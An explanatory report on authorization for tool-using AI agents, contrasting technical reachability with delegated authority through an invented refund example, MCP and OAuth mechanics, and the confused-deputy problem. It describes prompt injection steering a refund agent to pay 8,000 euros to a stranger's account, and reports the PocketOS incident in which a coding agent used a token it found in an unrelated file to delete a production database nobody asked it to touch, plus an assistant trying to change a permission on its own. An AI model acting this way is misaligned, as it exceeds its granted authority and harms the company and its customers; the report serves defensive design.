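# Technical reachability and delegated authority when AI agents act in enterprise systems

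## How an AI agent's request reaches a business system

An AI agent is a program that consults a large language model, calls other software according to what the model returns, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Companies connect agents to business systems such as payment services, customer databases, ticket queues and email. These connections have multiplied quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools take actions instead of only reading data.

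An agent with such connections can usually do far more than anyone has asked it to do. Its *reachability* is everything it can technically cause to happen with the network routes, tools and credentials it has. Its *delegated authority* is what someone entitled to decide has given it to do, for a stated purpose, within limits and for a time. The two differ because a company sets up a connection once for a whole kind of work, and people then assign tasks one at a time. Following a single request from end to end shows how wide the difference is and which component could detect it.

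### An invented example: the refund on order 4417

The company, people and figures in this example are invented. Dana works in customer support at an online retailer. She types a message asking the company's refund agent to refund 80 euros on order 4417.

Company rules let Dana refund up to 200 euros on orders assigned to her, and only to the original payment method. A manager must approve anything larger. Order 4417 is assigned to Dana and the customer paid by card, so she can refund 80 euros to that card without asking anyone.

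The agent calls the retailer's payment service through an API, the interface one program uses to call another. It presents an access token, a credential that lets the API accept its requests. The token has the scope `refunds:write`. A scope names a class of operations the token may be used for. This one covers creating refunds, with no limit on amount or recipient.

### From the sentence to the tool call

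Dana's sentence goes first to the agent program, the ordinary software around the model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes the loop between the program and the model. The program gives the model its context, which can include the user's request, the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. The model selects a tool in its output. The program calls the tool, receives the result and may add it to the context for another round.

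Many companies connect the program to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, described as the leader in adoption. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three components. The *host* is the application in which the agent runs. It creates internal *clients*, each of which communicates with exactly one *server*. The server, here the tool server, provides functions that the model can request. The full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the context it needs. In the refund case, the tool server therefore receives an order number and an amount, but does not need to receive the sentence in which Dana made her request.

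The model learns that a function exists from its tool registration. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the entry contains a unique name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. The client fetches these entries with a message named `tools/list`. The retailer's tool server lists a function `create_refund`, which takes an order number, an amount in euros and a destination for the money. The model picks this function and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the call. Without its technical headers, the message looks like this:

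```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "4417",
      "amount_eur": 80,
      "destination": "original_payment_method"
    }
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them based on its understanding of the context. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call, and it prescribes no particular way for users to interact with tools. An agent running unattended overnight can use the same messages as one that a person supervises.

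The model produces text, and a program turns that text into a request and sends it. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as a proposal that the surrounding system still has to decide on. The credential largely determines whether the system makes that decision and what information it uses.

### The credential that travels with the request

NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. It defines authorization as verifying that a requested action or service is approved for a specific entity. A payment service can therefore authenticate the agent requesting a refund without establishing whether anyone has approved that refund.

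OAuth is the standard that most of these systems use for the second job. Before OAuth, a person who wanted one application to fetch data from another typically handed over a password. The application then had everything the person had, for as long as the password lasted. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, the current draft of the standard, replace the password with an access token that can be narrower and shorter-lived. They define four roles:

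- The *resource owner* is an entity capable of granting access to the protected resource. When it is a person, as it is here, OAuth also speaks of the end-user. Dana has this role.
- The *client* is the application that makes requests on the resource owner's behalf. This is the agent program, and within it the MCP client.
- The *authorization server* issues access tokens, after it has authenticated the resource owner and obtained approval. The retailer runs one for its staff.
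- The *resource server* hosts the protected resource and accepts requests that come with a valid token. For the agent's call, this is the tool server.

The term "owner" describes Dana loosely, since the money belongs to the retailer. She can approve the agent's access only because the retailer's authorization server accepts approvals from her.

Dana gave that approval when she first connected the agent. The agent program opened a page of the authorization server in her browser, where she logged in and agreed to let the agent create refunds. Her password never passed through the agent. The authorization server returned a temporary code, and the agent program authenticated itself and exchanged the code for a token. In the common format that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the token's `client_id` field identifies the agent, `sub` identifies the user for whom it acts, `aud` (audience) identifies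 the server that may accept the token, and `scope` contains the label `refunds:write`. An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, without any user's approval.

From then on, every request includes the token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the tool server to validate the token each time and to confirm that the authorization server issued it for that tool server. The tool server should return error code 401 if the token is missing, invalid or expired, and 403 if its scope is too narrow. Authorization is optional in the protocol, however, and a tool server that runs as a local process gets its credentials from its environment instead.

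The tool server does not hold the money, so the request must go on to the payment service, which is the target system, where the action takes effect. According to South, tools are often wrappers around existing APIs, and in late 2025 MCP servers still frequently used custom methods to identify themselves to the systems behind them. The Model Context Protocol now forbids the server from passing along the token it received. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the server exchange that token for a new one, as the retailer's tool server does. The new token is addressed to the payment service and carries the same scope.

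| Component | Its part in the refund | Credential it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | States the task | Her own login, which the agent never receives |
| Language model | Chooses the tool and the arguments | None |
| Agent program | Turns the model's choice into a request and sends it | Token for the tool server, with `refunds:write` |
| Tool server | Checks the agent's token and calls the payment service | Token for the payment service, with `refunds:write` |
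| Payment service | Checks the tool server's token and pays out the money | None needed for this request |

### Choosing without holding the token

One component thus chooses the action and another holds the credential. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials or to those the tools need. They reason that a model with access to a token might use it, reveal it, or be tricked into doing either.

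The trick is *prompt injection*, in which the model treats text in the material the agent reads as an instruction and follows it. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. Suppose the agent looks up the customer's messages about order 4417 before it makes the refund, and one of them contains a line giving the correct refund as 8,000 euros, payable to a bank account listed below it. Dana did not write that line and may never see it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a connected system, such as an email inbox, can be both a place where an agent acts and a source of hostile text. They regard prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which the agent follows an outsider's words using the authority of the person who set the task (an example of what security researchers call a confused deputy).

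Keeping the token away from the model prevents theft of the token, but it does much less to prevent bad choices, because the agent program attaches the token to whatever call the model proposes. Injected text can therefore cause a wrong refund without mentioning a credential. A wrong refund can also happen without an attacker, since 80 euros is 8,000 cents and a model that confuses the two units will request 8,000 euros.

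### Where a decision could fall

Access control software often splits the work between two components. NIST's *Glossary* defines the *policy decision point* as the component that computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and the *policy enforcement point* as the one that enforces those decisions. In practice, the enforcement point holds each request until it receives a decision and blocks the request if access is denied.

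*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardizes the exchange between the enforcement point and the decision point. The enforcement point sends a *subject* (who is asking), an *action*, a *resource* (what the action applies to) and optionally a *context*, such as the time of day. The decision point returns true or false. The action and resource can each have further properties, so a request about Dana's refund could include the order number, the 80 euros and the destination. There is no third value for "ask a manager", but the answer can include an explanation or a requirement. One of the specification's examples is a refusal saying that a stronger login is needed, and a system could signal the need for a manager's approval in the same way.

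OAuth on its own makes the access decision much earlier. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorization server evaluates policy when it creates a token. If the token represents the authorized access, the resource server then needs only to validate it. They present this as a simplification, and for many applications it is one, because a company does not have to copy its rules to every server or query a central service on every call. But an agent may act long after the decision, and much may happen in between. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) notes that OAuth captures the user's consent once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. A resource server can still apply its own rules to each call, and Dissanayaka expects it to. However, the protocol does not supply those rules, and the retailer in the example has not written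 any into its tool server or its payment service.

When Dana agreed to let the agent create refunds, the authorization server received no amount or recipient. Suppose the model, misled by the customer's message, proposes refunding 8,000 euros on order 4417 to a stranger's bank account. The agent program sends the call with the usual token. The tool server checks that the token is genuine, unexpired, addressed to the right server and valid for refunds. It also checks the arguments against the schema, which accepts 8,000 because it is a number. The separate token sent to the payment service is valid too. A real payment service might well refuse to refund more than the customer paid, but the one in this example has no such limit. Neither server checks the refund against the 200-euro rule in the company's policy or Dana's request for 80 euros in the agent's conversation, so it goes through just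 as the refund Dana asked for would.

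## What routes, tool registrations, tokens and scopes establish

The 8,000 euro refund satisfied the four settings that applied to it in the retailer's systems: a network route, a tool registration, an access token and the token's scope. Whether anyone had authorized it depends instead on its arguments (the order, amount and destination), its purpose, its timing and its *principal*. The principal is the person, organization or program whose authority the request relies on.

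### Network routes

Network administrators decide which machines can connect to which others, usually when they install a system, long before anyone gives the agent a task. The retailer's administrators let the agent program connect to the tool server, and the tool server to the payment service. A request that reaches the payment service over such a route shows that the connection is possible and, at most, which machine opened it.

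Tool calls have traditionally exposed little of their contents to devices along the route. An MCP client can send all its calls to one web address, with the function's name and arguments in the body of the message. *MCP authorization patterns*, published by AuthZed, which sells authorization software, argues that a gateway cannot distinguish a safe lookup from a deletion because both appear as a request to a general address with a valid token.

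The July 2026 version of the protocol weakens that argument. Each request now also includes the method and the tool's name in its headers, where a gateway can read them without opening the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool's developer can also mark individual arguments, and the client then copies their values into headers. This works for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values but not for decimals. The retailer could expose the order number this way, and the amount too if it were given in whole cents.

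A gateway could then block every refund above 200 euros, but an administrator would have to write that rule in advance, and it would apply equally to every order and employee. It would stop the 8,000 euro refund, but also a 300 euro refund that a manager had approved.

### Tool registrations and their hints

The tool server's developers write the registration when they build the function. If `create_refund` appears in the list, the server offers that function, and if a call matches the schema, its arguments have the right form. A schema can also limit values, so the retailer's developers could cap refunds at 200 euros and accept only the original payment method as a destination. The 8,000 euro refund would then fail, but a refund of 180 euros would pass even though Dana asked for 80.

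The Model Context Protocol allows a server to list only the tools that the scopes on the caller's token permit, so different callers may see different lists. It does not allow a server to change the list as a side effect of earlier calls on the same connection. A server that follows the specification therefore cannot hide `create_refund` from the agent just because the agent has finished Dana's refund.

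The specification is stricter about identifiers. A tool that opens a shopping basket may return a basket number for the model to use in later calls. The specification calls such a number "a name, not a capability", meaning that having the number does not give the caller the right to use the basket. It recommends that the server check the caller's authorization for that basket on every call. Order numbers should be handled the same way, since anyone who has seen the number 4417 can put it in a request. The specification also requires servers to implement "proper access controls", but it lets each server's developers decide what those controls are.

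A registration can also contain hints about how the tool behaves. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged. If the tool does make changes, `destructiveHint` indicates whether they may be destructive or only add to what is there. A client can use these hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If a developer leaves them out, the protocol's default values mark the tool as making changes that may be destructive.

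The hints describe a tool's behavior to the client but don't restrict it. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain in a blog post that a server can falsely label a tool read-only and have it delete files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. The reviewers compromised by making every label a hint that clients must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee to build it into the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. Many servers omit the hints, some clients ignore the cautious defaults, and developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmation prompts as friction.

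Accurate hints would not solve the retailer's problem either, because they describe a tool rather than a specific call. The 80 euro refund and the 8,000 euro refund would have the same label. The retailer's developers could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false, because a refund adds a record to the payment system and deletes nothing, even though money sent to a stranger's account may never be recovered.

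A registration also does not describe what a tool can do in combination with others. The maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. They warn that once an agent can run arbitrary commands, a single injected instruction can be enough to leak data. The list of tools can therefore greatly understate what an agent can reach, since one general-purpose tool may give it access to systems that are not on the list.

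### Access tokens and scopes

The authorization server issued the agent's token when Dana connected the agent, so the token names her as the user. It would still name her if the instruction to issue a refund came from a customer's message.

A token remains valid until it expires, even if the task finishes sooner. If a token lasts an hour, the agent can use it for the whole hour, even if Dana's refund took four seconds. A token can also give the same access after a company changes what its staff may do. The cloud hosting company Railway warns administrators about this in its instructions for access groups, which restrict the projects that people can see. Turning the groups on does not change what a workspace token, a credential for one team's shared workspace, can reach.

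An API's developers define its scopes when they design it. The agent program later requests particular scopes, and the user accepts them. How much a scope covers varies between companies. Apps that connect to Railway through OAuth can request viewer, member or admin access, and on the consent screen the user chooses which workspaces or projects to share. With the retailer's `refunds:write` scope, the user has no such choice.

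Applied to the 8,000 euro refund, the four settings give these results:

| Setting | Result | Amount and recipient | Purpose | Principal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network route | Connection open | Not examined | Not recorded | At most, the sending machine | Open until an administrator closes it |
| Tool registration | Call well formed | Types checked, no limits set | The function's general use | Not recorded | Valid until the server changes its list |
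| Access token | Genuine and unexpired | Not recorded | Not recorded | Dana and the agent, whoever prompted the refund | Ends with the credential, not the task |
| Scope | Covers creating refunds | No limit | Refunds in general | Not recorded | Same as the token |

### Why the same settings fit both refunds

The argument that reachability does not imply authority rests on four premises.

1. The retailer fixes the route, the registration, the token and the scope before anyone gives the agent a particular task, and they mostly stay the same from one task to the next.
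2. Each of them admits a class of requests, such as all well-formed calls to `create_refund` or all refunds that the agent requests for Dana before the token expires.
3. Two requests that use the same route, function, argument types and token get the same result from these checks.
4. The class contains requests that someone has authorized and requests that nobody has.

It follows that a request can pass every check without anyone having authorized it.

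A stricter rule based on the same information would not help. The retailer's four checks consider only a request's route, function, argument types, and token with its scope. These are identical for the 80 euro refund to the customer's card and the 8,000 euro refund to the stranger's account, so any rule that uses only this information must allow both or refuse both. The retailer could block both by revoking the token, but it wants to allow the first and refuse the second. That requires other information, such as the amount together with what Dana asked for.

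This conclusion applies only to requests that pass the technical checks. An expired token stops a refund quite reliably, even one that Dana wants, and a company that narrows its agent's reach also limits the damage the agent can do. An action can also be authorized but technically impossible. If the developers had capped refunds at 200 euros in the schema, the agent could not make a 300 euro refund even if a manager authorized it.

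### The token as a grant of authorization

One objection is that an OAuth token is by definition a grant of authorization. An early specification from the Model Context Protocol (2025) describes clients making requests "on behalf of resource owners", and Dana logged in and agreed that the agent could create refunds. On this view, the retailer accepted a broad grant, and the 8,000 euro refund is a regrettable use of authority the agent had.

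Dana's approval was real, so the dispute is about what she approved. She agreed that the agent could create refunds for her, without having a particular refund in mind. She also had no authority to approve an 8,000-euro refund, because company rules limit her to 200 euros. The token therefore permits more than she could authorize. Some systems prevent this. If an app asks Railway for admin access to a workspace and the user is only a member, the token gets member access. Railway can do this because it records each user's role, whereas the retailer's payment service has no record of the 200-euro limit.

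A token does more than prove identity, because its scope also excludes some actions. The refund agent cannot use its token to change salaries, for instance, and if nobody wants it to, the scope has enforced a decision. AuthZed comes close to treating the token as proof of identity alone when it writes that the OAuth flow provides no answer about what the caller may do.

The objection does hold where someone entitled to decide for the company has accepted every action within a scope. That decision makes reachability and authority coincide. For example, if an agent can only read the shop's public opening hours, the company may well not care which hours it reads or why.

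In ordinary software, the code often limits how a broad token is used, even when nobody planned it that way. Suppose the retailer gives a token with `refunds:write` to a nightly script that refunds cancelled orders. A developer wrote the rule for choosing the orders and amounts, and colleagues could review it before the script ran. The token permitted other refunds, but the script issued only those the rule selected. When the company gives the same token to an agent, the model chooses the refunds after the token is granted, and no reviewed rule narrows that choice.

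### What three agent frameworks check by default

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether the software companies use to build agents supplies a check on individual calls. It covers three general libraries for building agents, LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex, as well as the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

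Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, read the public source code of each at recorded versions to see whether it checks the actual argument values of a model's proposed tool call against an authorization policy before the call takes effect. To count, the check had to be deterministic and active by default, and it had to *fail closed*, meaning that the program refuses the action whenever it cannot complete the check.

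In LangChain's older design, a parser turns the model's output into a tool name and inputs, and the program looks up the name in a table and runs the matching tool. LangGraph does much the same in its `ToolNode` component. The tool code that both share usually validates the form of the inputs, but Mellafe Zuvic found no default step that then checks their values against a policy before the tool runs. Developers can attach callbacks, which are functions that run at set moments, but a callback's return value does not work as a fail-closed veto. They can also add a step that asks a person, though this is not the default.

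LlamaIndex's multi-agent workflow checks whether a tool with the proposed name exists and, if so, calls it with the model's arguments. If none exists, the model receives a "not found" result, and the program does not treat the attempt as a security event. A person is consulted only if the tool's author has written that step into the tool.

The Stripe toolkit comes closest to the retailer's situation. Developers choose which actions to enable, and Stripe's restricted keys limit what the agent can do with the account. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, currency, customer and payment reference that the model supplies. All three products control which tools an agent gets, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating, but none authorizes individual calls by default.

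To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic defined LangChain tools over a simulated merchant system and set the model's output in advance to a tool call that would change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code made the change. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account was not on an approved list.

Fixing the model's output shows how the code handles a bad proposal, but not how often models make one. On frequency, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models in which injected text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60 percent of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19 percent. Individual models varied widely. Some cheaper models attempted it every time, and one flagship model never did. These rates count attempts in a sandbox,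 not successful thefts.

The audit covers three products at particular versions with their default settings. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine the remote MCP server that Stripe operates, test any live service or report a specific vulnerability. The developers of these frameworks could fairly reply that they can't build in a retailer's 200-euro rule because they have no way of knowing it, but that wouldn't explain why the frameworks lack a default step that holds the call until the retailer's own rule has approved it. A company that uses them has to add that step itself.

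### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the founder's account.

The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains. The agent deleted the volume, which held production data, with a single request to Railway's API, and the deletion took nine seconds.

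When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The model generated this reply after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The important facts do not depend on the reply. Crane had not asked for any deletion, and in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Abdelwahab also confirms that the request was authenticated and that the API treated it like any other.

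When critics suggested that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, according to Information Age, "Didn't give it access, it found it". An agent's reachability includes every credential it can find, whether or not anyone meant it to have them. The agent also didn't need a registered tool to delete volumes, because it could send the request with a general command-line program. Railway offered agents a more restricted set of tools, but the agent did not use them. Crane adds that written rules in Cursor and in the PocketOS project told the agent not to take destructive steps unless asked, and concludes that such rules are only advisory.

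Early reports, following Crane's post, described the loss as permanent. Crane had written that the newest usable backup was three months old and that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover anything more. Rental businesses spent that Saturday serving customers whose bookings they could not see. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's update of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all of it back. Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

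At the time, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. The company knew about the difference, which an employee explains in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API. An agent with a suitable token can still order a deletion that nobody authorized, but the customer now has 48 hours to undo it.

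The data theft through Drift, an AI chat agent made by Salesloft, had a different cause. Many companies had connected Drift to their customer records at Salesforce. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections. From 8 to 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to export data from Salesforce. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected (The Hacker News, 2025). As at PocketOS, the tokens were valid. The theft involved no vulnerability in Salesforce (Krebs on Security, 2025).

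The holder of the Drift tokens, however, was an outsider with no right to use them at all. Checking who presented a token could have exposed the theft, and Salesloft could end the misuse by having customers reconnect Drift, which invalidated the old tokens. At PocketOS, the request came from the company's own agent on a developer's machine, so confirming the agent's identity would not have shown that the deletion was unauthorized.

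### Whether finer scopes would close the gap

The PocketOS case supports another objection, that coarse scopes are the problem and finer ones would solve it. Crane's token was the broadest kind Railway issues, with access to the whole account. Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed but that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. A project token, the narrowest kind, reaches only one environment in one project, so one confined to staging would have kept the agent away from the production volume.

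Such a token may not have suited Crane's purpose. Railway's project tokens limit access by environment, so if the domains belonged to production services, Crane would have needed a token for the production environment, which contained the volume. Crane complains that Railway's tokens did not distinguish between operations, so a token made for managing domains could also delete storage. Scytale, whose compliance software connects to Railway, also tells its customers that the tokens have no permission scopes. Crane's objection is correct on this point, because a scope limited to domain changes would have stopped the deletion in any environment.

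A narrower scope still allows a class of requests. With a token limited to domain changes, an agent whose task was to add one domain could remove another that customers were using. The retailer would have the same problem if it replaced `refunds:write` with a scope for refunds of up to 200 euros to the original payment method. The 8,000 euro refund would fail, but the agent could still refund 180 euros on order 4417, refund 80 euros on the wrong order or pay the right refund twice.

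The retailer could narrow the scope to one refund of 80 euros on order 4417, to the customer's card, today. A token with that scope would distinguish Dana's refund from all the others. But nobody could have issued it when Dana first connected the agent, because she had not yet decided to make this refund. The token therefore falls outside the first premise, that the retailer fixes its settings before the task. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension can carry such details. The objection succeeds for such credentials, provided someone entitled to approve the refund settles the details after the task is known.

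## What delegated authority is

A token for one refund of 80 euros on order 4417 is only as good as the approval behind it. Such an approval has eight parts: the grantor, the recipient, the action, the object the action applies to, the limits, the purpose, the duration, and any power to pass it on. An agent has delegated authority for an action if the action fits all of them. For Dana's refund they are as follows:

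| Part | Dana's refund | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Dana, within what the retailer lets her decide | Her login and the company's rules |
| Recipient | The refund agent | She addressed the message to it |
| Action | One refund | Her message |
| Object | Order 4417 | Her message |
| Limits | 80 euros, to the original payment method | Her message for the amount, company rules for the destination |
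| Purpose | Paying this customer back | Implied |
| Duration | Until the agent has made the refund | Implied |
| Passing on | Only to the tool server, for this call | Implied by how the retailer connected the agent |

Dana's sentence specifies the action, the order and the amount. Company rules and the circumstances supply the rest. Turning all of this into a record that software can check is a separate problem.

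The grantor's own position limits every other part of the grant. Dana could ask just as clearly for a 300 euro refund, but the agent would have no authority to issue it until a manager approved. A grant can also be much broader than Dana's. A manager could tell the agent to refund up to 50 euros on every order from a recalled batch until Friday. That grant would have the same eight parts but cover a class of orders instead of one.

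### Entitlement, identity and intent

An *entitlement* is a permission that a system's access rules give to an identity, whatever the task. An agent can reach more than its entitlements allow if it finds someone else's token, as the PocketOS agent did.

Entitlements usually cover more than any one task needs. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes a government purchasing specialist who can open several document repositories. An agent that summarizes documents in one of them may need to read only one dataset. Entitlements can also exceed the authority of the person who holds them, as Dana's do in the payment service.

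Identity is also separate from delegated authority. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* uses the example of a fictional employee, Emily, who asks a company assistant for access to a dashboard. Her sign-in establishes who she is and her request establishes what she wants, but neither establishes what the assistant may do for her.

Dana's intent is what she wants, which can differ from what she has authority to do. She may want to refund 300 euros without having the authority. She may also type 180 when she means 80, and so authorize a refund she did not intend. An agent that acts on its own reading of someone's intent can exceed its authority even when no attacker is involved. Biometric Update's article describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline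 was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permission itself, which nobody had told it to do.

### How far the power of attorney comparison goes

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorizes another to act for them, for example to sell a particular house. A well-drafted one specifies much the same things as Dana's approval. The buyer's lawyer can ask to read it and refuse to proceed if it names a different house. The holder normally cannot pass the power to someone else unless the document allows it.

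The comparison is weakest for the recipient of the power. An agent program has no money and owes the grantor none of the legal duties that a human representative can be sued for breaking. A human representative can also tell a buyer's note from a seller's instruction, but a model may treat a customer's message as if Dana had written it. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a report on a conference panel about liability, lawmakers and courts developed the law of delegation with estate agents and other human representatives in mind. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer on the panel, said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations.

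Unlike the house owner, Dana is passing on authority that she holds only as an employee. The money belongs to the retailer, so the retailer decides whether she may pass that authority to a program. The payment service also receives only a token, whereas the buyer's lawyer has a document to read.

A court can hold a person to a deal their representative had no actual authority to make, if the person's own conduct led the other side to believe the representative had that authority. A company that issues a broad token to its AI agent might be held to the agent's actions in the same way. Whether anyone authorized an action therefore doesn't determine who has to bear the loss from it.

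### When the agent may do what the user may not

Suppose Dana asks the agent for the 300 euro refund without going to a manager, and the agent makes it. She has no right to make that refund, but the agent can make it because its token has no limit on the amount. The agent is a *confused deputy*, a program led to use its own privileges for someone who lacks them.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, the company gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

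The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse to write to all other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse to write to SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to it. Refusing BILL by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare granted the license.

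He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by choosing one of the two before opening a file. Some applications soon needed more than two, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. By then, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

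The 8,000 euro refund has the same structure, because the customer's message supplies a bank account much as the Tymshare user supplied a file name. A proxy can keep credentials away from agents. But in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, argues that the proxy is itself a confused deputy if it attaches the credential to any request the agent makes.

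Siu, He and colleagues (2026) formally define the confused deputy problem for AI agents in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They record permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) means that a may access or influence b. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for an authenticated user, and (agent, target) is in R but (user, target) is not. In their example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent queries the personnel database, which it has access to but the employee does not.

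This definition misses some cases that Hardy's account would include. A pair in R contains no amount, so if Dana may use the payment service at all, her 300 euro refund falls outside the definition unless the retailer treats large refunds as a separate target. Taken literally, the definition also covers the compiler's legitimate work, because the license existed so that the compiler could write to STAT when its users could not.

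### Why intersecting entitlements solves only that case

Thakker's remedy is to give the agent its own identity and attach the user's identity to each request, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Suppose the retailer adopts this rule and also records Dana's limits in the payment service. If U is the set of refunds that Dana's entitlements allow and G is the set that the agent's entitlements allow, the service now accepts only refunds in U ∩ G. The 300 euro refund is in G but not in U, so the service refuses it. The salary query fails in the same way.

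The rule can block legitimate actions. It would have protected Tymshare's billing records, but applying it to every file the compiler opened would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics. At the retailer, the rule would block the 300 euro refund even after a manager had approved it, unless the service checked the request against the manager's entitlements instead of Dana's.

The intersection of U and G can include actions that the user may take but did not ask for. A refund of 180 euros on order 4417 to the customer's card is in U, because Dana may make it, and it is also in G. Neither set changes when she types her message, so the intersection is the same whether she asks for a refund of 80 euros, 180 euros or none.

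Siu and colleagues illustrate the same kind of overreach with a cooking assistant. A user asks it to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a brand of pan, and the assistant adds a skillet to the basket. Both the user and the assistant can buy skillets, but the user didn't ask for one. To catch this, Siu and colleagues compare each action, and the steps before it, with the objective in the user's request. They define these comparisons as ideal judgments, which real systems can approximate with formal verification or a second language model. They regard accurate approximation as an open problem.

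Siu and colleagues also describe a subtler case, in which the user asked for the purchase but an outsider chose one of its details. The recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876", and the assistant pays with that card. The purchase serves the user's objective, but they count it as a violation because only the user should choose the card.

Their combined formula does not support this. It requires every action to serve the objective, and it allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the objective. Any action that meets the first requirement therefore also passes the test of sources, so that test never blocks anything on its own. Only the formula's separate rule about data flows could still stop the payment. The exception has a sensible basis, since a user who says "follow this recipe" wants the assistant to use its oven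 temperature. But that user has delegated only the cooking details to the page, not the choice of how to pay.

### Shared channels, scheduled runs and unclear instructions

In a shared conversation, the person who asks an agent for something may not be the person whose authority the agent uses. Suppose a chief financial officer connects an agent to the company's accounts and adds it to a chat channel with 40 colleagues. An analyst in the channel asks for next quarter's forecast. The analyst has logged in, so if they are entitled to see the forecast, the intersection rule allows the agent to answer. The other 39 colleagues can then read the answer too.

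Siu and colleagues would examine the recipients, because their *data isolation* property requires that the source of each piece of information has permission to send it to every destination. The company could apply this by letting the agent post only what everyone in the channel may see. That is safe, but it would also prevent the agent from announcing a figure that the finance chief has decided to release. The finance chief has to set the audience as one of the limits of the grant, and the analyst's question cannot widen it.

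A scheduled agent has no user, so there are no user entitlements to intersect with its own. Thakker distinguishes a task for one person from a job for the business. An agent that sorts support tickets handles all customers' tickets, so he would run it under its own identity and let it read the queue but change only routing and labels. The grantor in such a case is the company, acting through whoever is responsible for the job. If the retailer ran its refund agent every night over cancelled orders, Dana's 200-euro limit would not automatically apply, and someone would have to set a limit for the job itself.

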